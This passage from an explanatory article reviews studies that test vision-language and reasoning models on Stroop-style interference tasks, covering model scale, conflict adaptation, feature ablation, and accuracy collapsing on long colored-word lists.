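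The closest of these findings to the Stroop effect comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. They are slower when a pairing goes against a common stereotype. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes giving reasoning models a version of this test. The models also took more reasoning steps when the information defied a stereotype. As in the Stroop task, a familiar association interfered with following a rule and led to extra processing.

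None of these studies used colored words. Researchers could show a reasoning model congruent, neutral and incongruent words and count the tokens it writes before answering. The count could mislead, because a model might write more about an incongruent word just to remark that the picture looks like a Stroop test. Measuring accuracy at several token limits would avoid that problem and come close to the forced-response method.

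### Does a larger model have more time?

Wang and colleagues used model size as a substitute for time. A network with more parameters does more computation on each image, so they argue that a series of models from small to large can reproduce the curve that people show as they get more time.

Besides colored words and labeled objects, the researchers tested their 47 models on flanker tasks and pictures with other conflicts, such as a fancy cake labeled "plain". They say the benchmark has 4,410 tasks, but their breakdown lists 4,410 realistic tasks plus 2,732 classic ones. On ordinary tasks, average accuracy fell from 85.2 percent for congruent stimuli to 56.7 percent for incongruent ones. On "squared" tasks, which contain two conflicts, it fell from 63.4 to 29.7 percent.

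*Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* describes the squared Stroop task as people do it. A target, such as RED in blue ink, appears above two options, the words RED and BLUE, each in red or blue ink. The correct option names the target's ink color. Here that is BLUE, even if BLUE is in red ink. People have to ignore both the target's word and the options' ink colors.

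The averages conceal large differences between the tasks:

| Conflict | Congruent | Incongruent | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in another ink color | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7 |
| Wrong label embedded in the scene | 86.4% | 85.1% | 1.3 |
| Wrong word laid over a photograph | 97.7% | 81.3% | 16.4 |
| Scene that contradicts general knowledge | 95.1% | 69.4% | 25.8 |
| Wrong label for a property, such as style or mood | 97.1% | 56.2% | 40.9 |
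| Squared Stroop | 59.1% | 36.6% | 22.5 |

The published figures don't all agree. Every one of the ten ordinary task types has a congruent score above 85.2 percent, so 85.2 can't be their average. The ten drops average about 13 points, less than half the headline difference of 28.5. The text also lists flanker tasks among those with the largest effects, at over 40 points, but their drops in the detailed results are 1.3 and 3.5 points. Perhaps the two sets of figures cover different models. It's safe to conclude that conflict lowered these models' scores, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

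Model size affected the two kinds of task differently. In the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, small models did much worse on incongruent stimuli than on congruent ones, while the largest did about equally well on both. In the squared versions, small models performed at chance on all stimuli, while larger ones scored above chance on congruent stimuli and below it on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues match the squared results to the dip in the human curve and the ordinary results to its recovery.

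However, no single task produced the whole curve. Joining the pieces requires assuming that a hard conflict with a lot of computation is equivalent to an easy conflict with little computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their largest models never recovered on the squared tasks, whereas people eventually do.

The human curve also tracks the same people as they get more time, whereas the models' curve compares separate networks that differ in training data, image encoders and instruction training as well as size. A larger model may just be better at recognizing what is in the picture or interpreting the question. Comparing ten-year-olds with adults would give a similar curve for many tasks, even though age doesn't measure how long someone spent on a question.

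A shortcut could also explain the dip. Wang and colleagues argue that below-chance scores show real conflict, because a model relying on a superficial shortcut would improve steadily with size. But in the human version of the squared Stroop task, always picking the option that looks most like the target would produce the dip. If the target is BLUE in blue and the options are BLUE in blue and RED in red, a model that does this is right. If the target is RED in blue and the options are RED in blue and BLUE in red, it picks RED and is wrong. It would score 100 percent on fully congruent displays and zero on fully incongruent ones without reading anything. If the models' displays had the same structure, larger models could have fallen below chance because they were better at spotting a match.

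Comparing models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, would remove some of these problems, and varying the reasoning limit of a single model would remove more. If that model's accuracy on conflicting words started at chance, fell below chance and then recovered as the limit rose, the similarity to people would be much stronger.

### Doing better after a conflict

People do better on an incongruent stimulus when the one before it was also incongruent. Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin described this in 1992, and psychologists call it conflict adaptation:

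conflict adaptation = accuracy on an incongruent stimulus after an incongruent one − accuracy on an incongruent stimulus after a congruent one

It appears in response times as a smaller delay. To explain this, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the brain monitors how strongly possible responses compete, and that strong competition leads to more control on the next trial.

Multiplying the activations of two competing responses gives a simple measure of their conflict. In Cohen and colleagues' network, a conflicting word left the two responses at 0.63 and 0.37, for a product of 0.23. A matching word left them at 0.82 and 0.18, for a product of 0.15. On Botvinick's account, the greater conflict would strengthen the input from the task unit, making the next ink color easier to name.

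CLIP can't adapt like this, because it retains nothing from one image to the next. A generative model can adapt if both stimuli are in its input, so Hu put two colored words in each picture. The two words never shared a color, in either meaning or ink, so a model couldn't do better on the second just by repeating something from the first.

Hu measured the probability each model gave to the correct second color. Twelve of the 13 models gave it a higher probability when the first word was incongruent. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, whose perfect accuracy left little room to improve.

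People respond to one stimulus before they see the next, but these models had the whole picture from the start. Hu also raises the possibility that a conflict helps a model understand the task. If the first word is RED in red, "red" is the right answer whether the task is reading or naming inks. If it is RED in blue, the answer "blue" fits only ink naming. After such a conflict, a model that continues the pattern of its own answers would do better on the second word, even without monitoring conflict.

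Putting a row of Xs in the first position would help separate these explanations. Naming the color of the Xs involves no conflict but shows that the task is to name the ink color. If models then did as well on the second word as they do after an incongruent word, the clearer task would explain their improvement. If they did worse, conflict itself would seem to matter.

### Removing part of a model

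Hu also looked for the source of this behavior inside InternVL 3.5 4B, using transcoders, which are small networks that break a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. The transcoders came from the language model InternVL was built on, so the match isn't perfect. Hu grouped features that activated together and looked for groups that responded to the color red, to the word RED and to conflict.

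The color and the word each had one group of features in the early layers and one in the late layers, and the groups partly overlapped. The word's group was larger in the early layers, which Hu compares to the way people read more automatically than they name colors. But the color's group was larger in the late layers, and the number of features doesn't show how much influence they have.

One group in layers 24 and 25 was more active on the second word when the first had been incongruent. Switching it off produced many more errors on incongruent second words:

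| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed. These features matter when word and ink conflict, but they may not be specific to resolving conflict. A model can get a congruent word right by reading it, so damage to its color naming or its understanding of the task wouldn't cause errors on those words. The altered model sometimes answered "ink" instead of giving a second color, which suggests that it understood the instruction less well. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and Hu thinks they have a general function. Testing the altered model on colored Xs would show whether it could still name colors when there was nothing to read.

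The group doesn't seem to produce the adaptation on its own either. Before the change, the model made 15 percentage points fewer errors after an incongruent word than after a congruent one. Afterwards the difference was 38 points. Part of that growth reflects the low error rates before the change, since the odds ratio fell from about 8 to 5.5. But a large advantage remained, so most of the adaptation must come from elsewhere in the network.

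### Forty words in one picture

Hu's models had to keep to the instruction for two words, while Stroop's students kept to it for a hundred at a time. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that models failed the color Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. *PNAS Nexus* published the work in June 2026, but the main tests predate the March 2025 preprint and used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

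Each picture held between one and forty words. The words were all congruent, all incongruent, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, or strings of the letter X. The models had to name the colors or, in a separate task, read the words. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* give these accuracies for naming the colors of all-incongruent lists:

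| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | – |
| 10 | 57% | – |
| 20 | 22% | 76% |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

People maintain around 95 percent accuracy even in sessions of up to an hour, according to TechRadar. In the mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the incongruent words fell close to zero. Some press accounts combine the two conditions. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports 1 percent accuracy for GPT-4o at twenty and forty words, which appears to be the figure for mixed lists.

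GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91 percent at five words to 15 percent at forty, and the extra chances for error in a longer list don't explain the drop. If the scores count individual words, a longer list shouldn't lower them unless something about it makes each word harder. Even if a list counted as correct only when every word was right, a constant error rate would have lowered accuracy only to 0.91⁸, or 47 percent, at forty words.

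The models named the colors of the X strings almost perfectly, and they read words almost perfectly too. So when they misnamed the colors of conflicting words, they hadn't simply lost their place or failed to see the colors. This is stronger evidence than most Stroop tests of models provide, because most lack neutral stimuli like the X strings.

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure to increase control as interference builds. This looks like the opposite of Hu's finding that models do better after a conflict, but the two results could have the same cause. A generative model's input includes the answers it has already written, and it tends to continue their pattern. Two or three correct ink colors show which task to do, which would help with the next word. But once the model reads a word instead of naming its ink color, the list contains an example of the wrong task, and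 each further error of this kind adds another.

This would also explain why mixed lists are harder. A congruent word has the same answer whether the model reads the word or names its color, so a correct answer doesn't help keep the model on the right task. Hu's models did worse on an incongruent word when it followed a congruent one. People also show more interference when congruent words are common, but they don't drift into reading the whole list instead of naming the colors.

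One could easily test this explanation by correcting a model's answers as it goes. If GPT-4o stayed accurate at forty words when every earlier answer on its list was right, its own mistakes would be a large part of the problem. If its accuracy still collapsed, the length of the list or the number of competing words would be the more likely cause.

A model can recognize the Stroop task and still make errors. On January 10, 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten color words, each shown in a conflicting color, without any instructions. It identified the task and listed each word with its color, but got only seven of the ten pairs right.

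### Does running code count?

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that these models showed only "slight" improvements over the earlier ones. The exception was GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which did the task flawlessly when it wrote and ran a program.

Patel told Dolan that any strategy that avoids suppressing the word "defeats the purpose of the Stroop task", and compared such strategies to a person blurring their vision. Raz and colleagues used eye drops in their hypnosis research to rule out that kind of cheating. A program that measures pixel color never reads the word, so its success doesn't show whether the model can suppress a word it has read.

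The score still matters for other purposes. A correct list is enough for someone who just needs the ink colors, and choosing a tool that avoids the interference takes some understanding of the task. But Patel also says the models run code only some of the time, so users can't count on it.

Patel treats reasoning, like code, as a way of avoiding the task, which seems too strict. Stroop's students took much longer over conflicting words, and their results still counted. A generative model can take extra time only by writing more tokens. If people may slow down, a fair comparison should also let a model reason, provided that it works from the picture and doesn't use a program to do the task. The reasoning might still be a trick, such as converting each color to a code before naming it, so researchers would have to read the reasoning as well as count its tokens.

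### Emerging control or a missing part?

Wang and colleagues point out that the models in their study, unlike Cohen and colleagues' network, have no special unit for directing attention to the task. Because larger models resolve more conflicts anyway, they conclude that control can emerge from ordinary training and scale. But Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers need an added mechanism for executive control. Patel explains to Dolan that a transformer can only give the instruction more weight than the word, whereas a person can use a goal to inhibit the word from the start.

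The measurements conflict less than these conclusions do. Wang and colleagues' models averaged 93 percent accuracy on incongruent ink colors when shown one word at a time, and GPT-4o got 91 percent with five words. The collapse came with longer lists, which Wang and colleagues didn't use. A model can apparently have enough control to name the ink color of a single word but not to get through a list of forty.

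Wang and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that their models have a general ability to resolve conflict. The models averaged 93 percent on conflicting inks but only 56 percent when a label contradicted a property such as a cake's style. A general ability to resist misleading words should have helped in both tasks. However, properties like "plain" and "fancy" may be harder to judge even without a misleading label, and there were no neutral labels to check this.

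*CogBattery*, published in July 2026, gives mixed support to the idea that larger models have more human-like control. In its text-only Stroop task, 54 open models answered with the conflicting word 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. The largest models came closer to people on this task, but larger models were not consistently closer across the battery's 13 tasks.

The case for a limit built into transformers is no more secure, because a few models failing a test can't show that no transformer could pass it. Patel accepts this. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. Patel would regard that as control learned for one task through exposure, not as general control. But this makes the claimed limit hard to test with the Stroop task alone, because a pass could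 always be attributed to practice. Human control also improves with practice; Stroop's students cut their interference by more than half in eight days.

Transfer to a new conflict would be better evidence. Researchers could train a model on long lists of colored words until it stopped reading them, then ask it to count digits whose values conflict with their number, such as four copies of the digit 2. If the training improved its counting, the model would have learned something more general than naming inks. Otherwise, Patel's description would fit. People should do the same training and counting task, since their improvement might not transfer either.

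The long-list results also need repeating on newer models. Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2 in spring 2026 used single words, so they don't show whether the collapse at forty words persists. The September 2025 tests are too old to answer this for models released in late 2026. A new test should record separately whether each model answered directly, reasoned in text or ran code.
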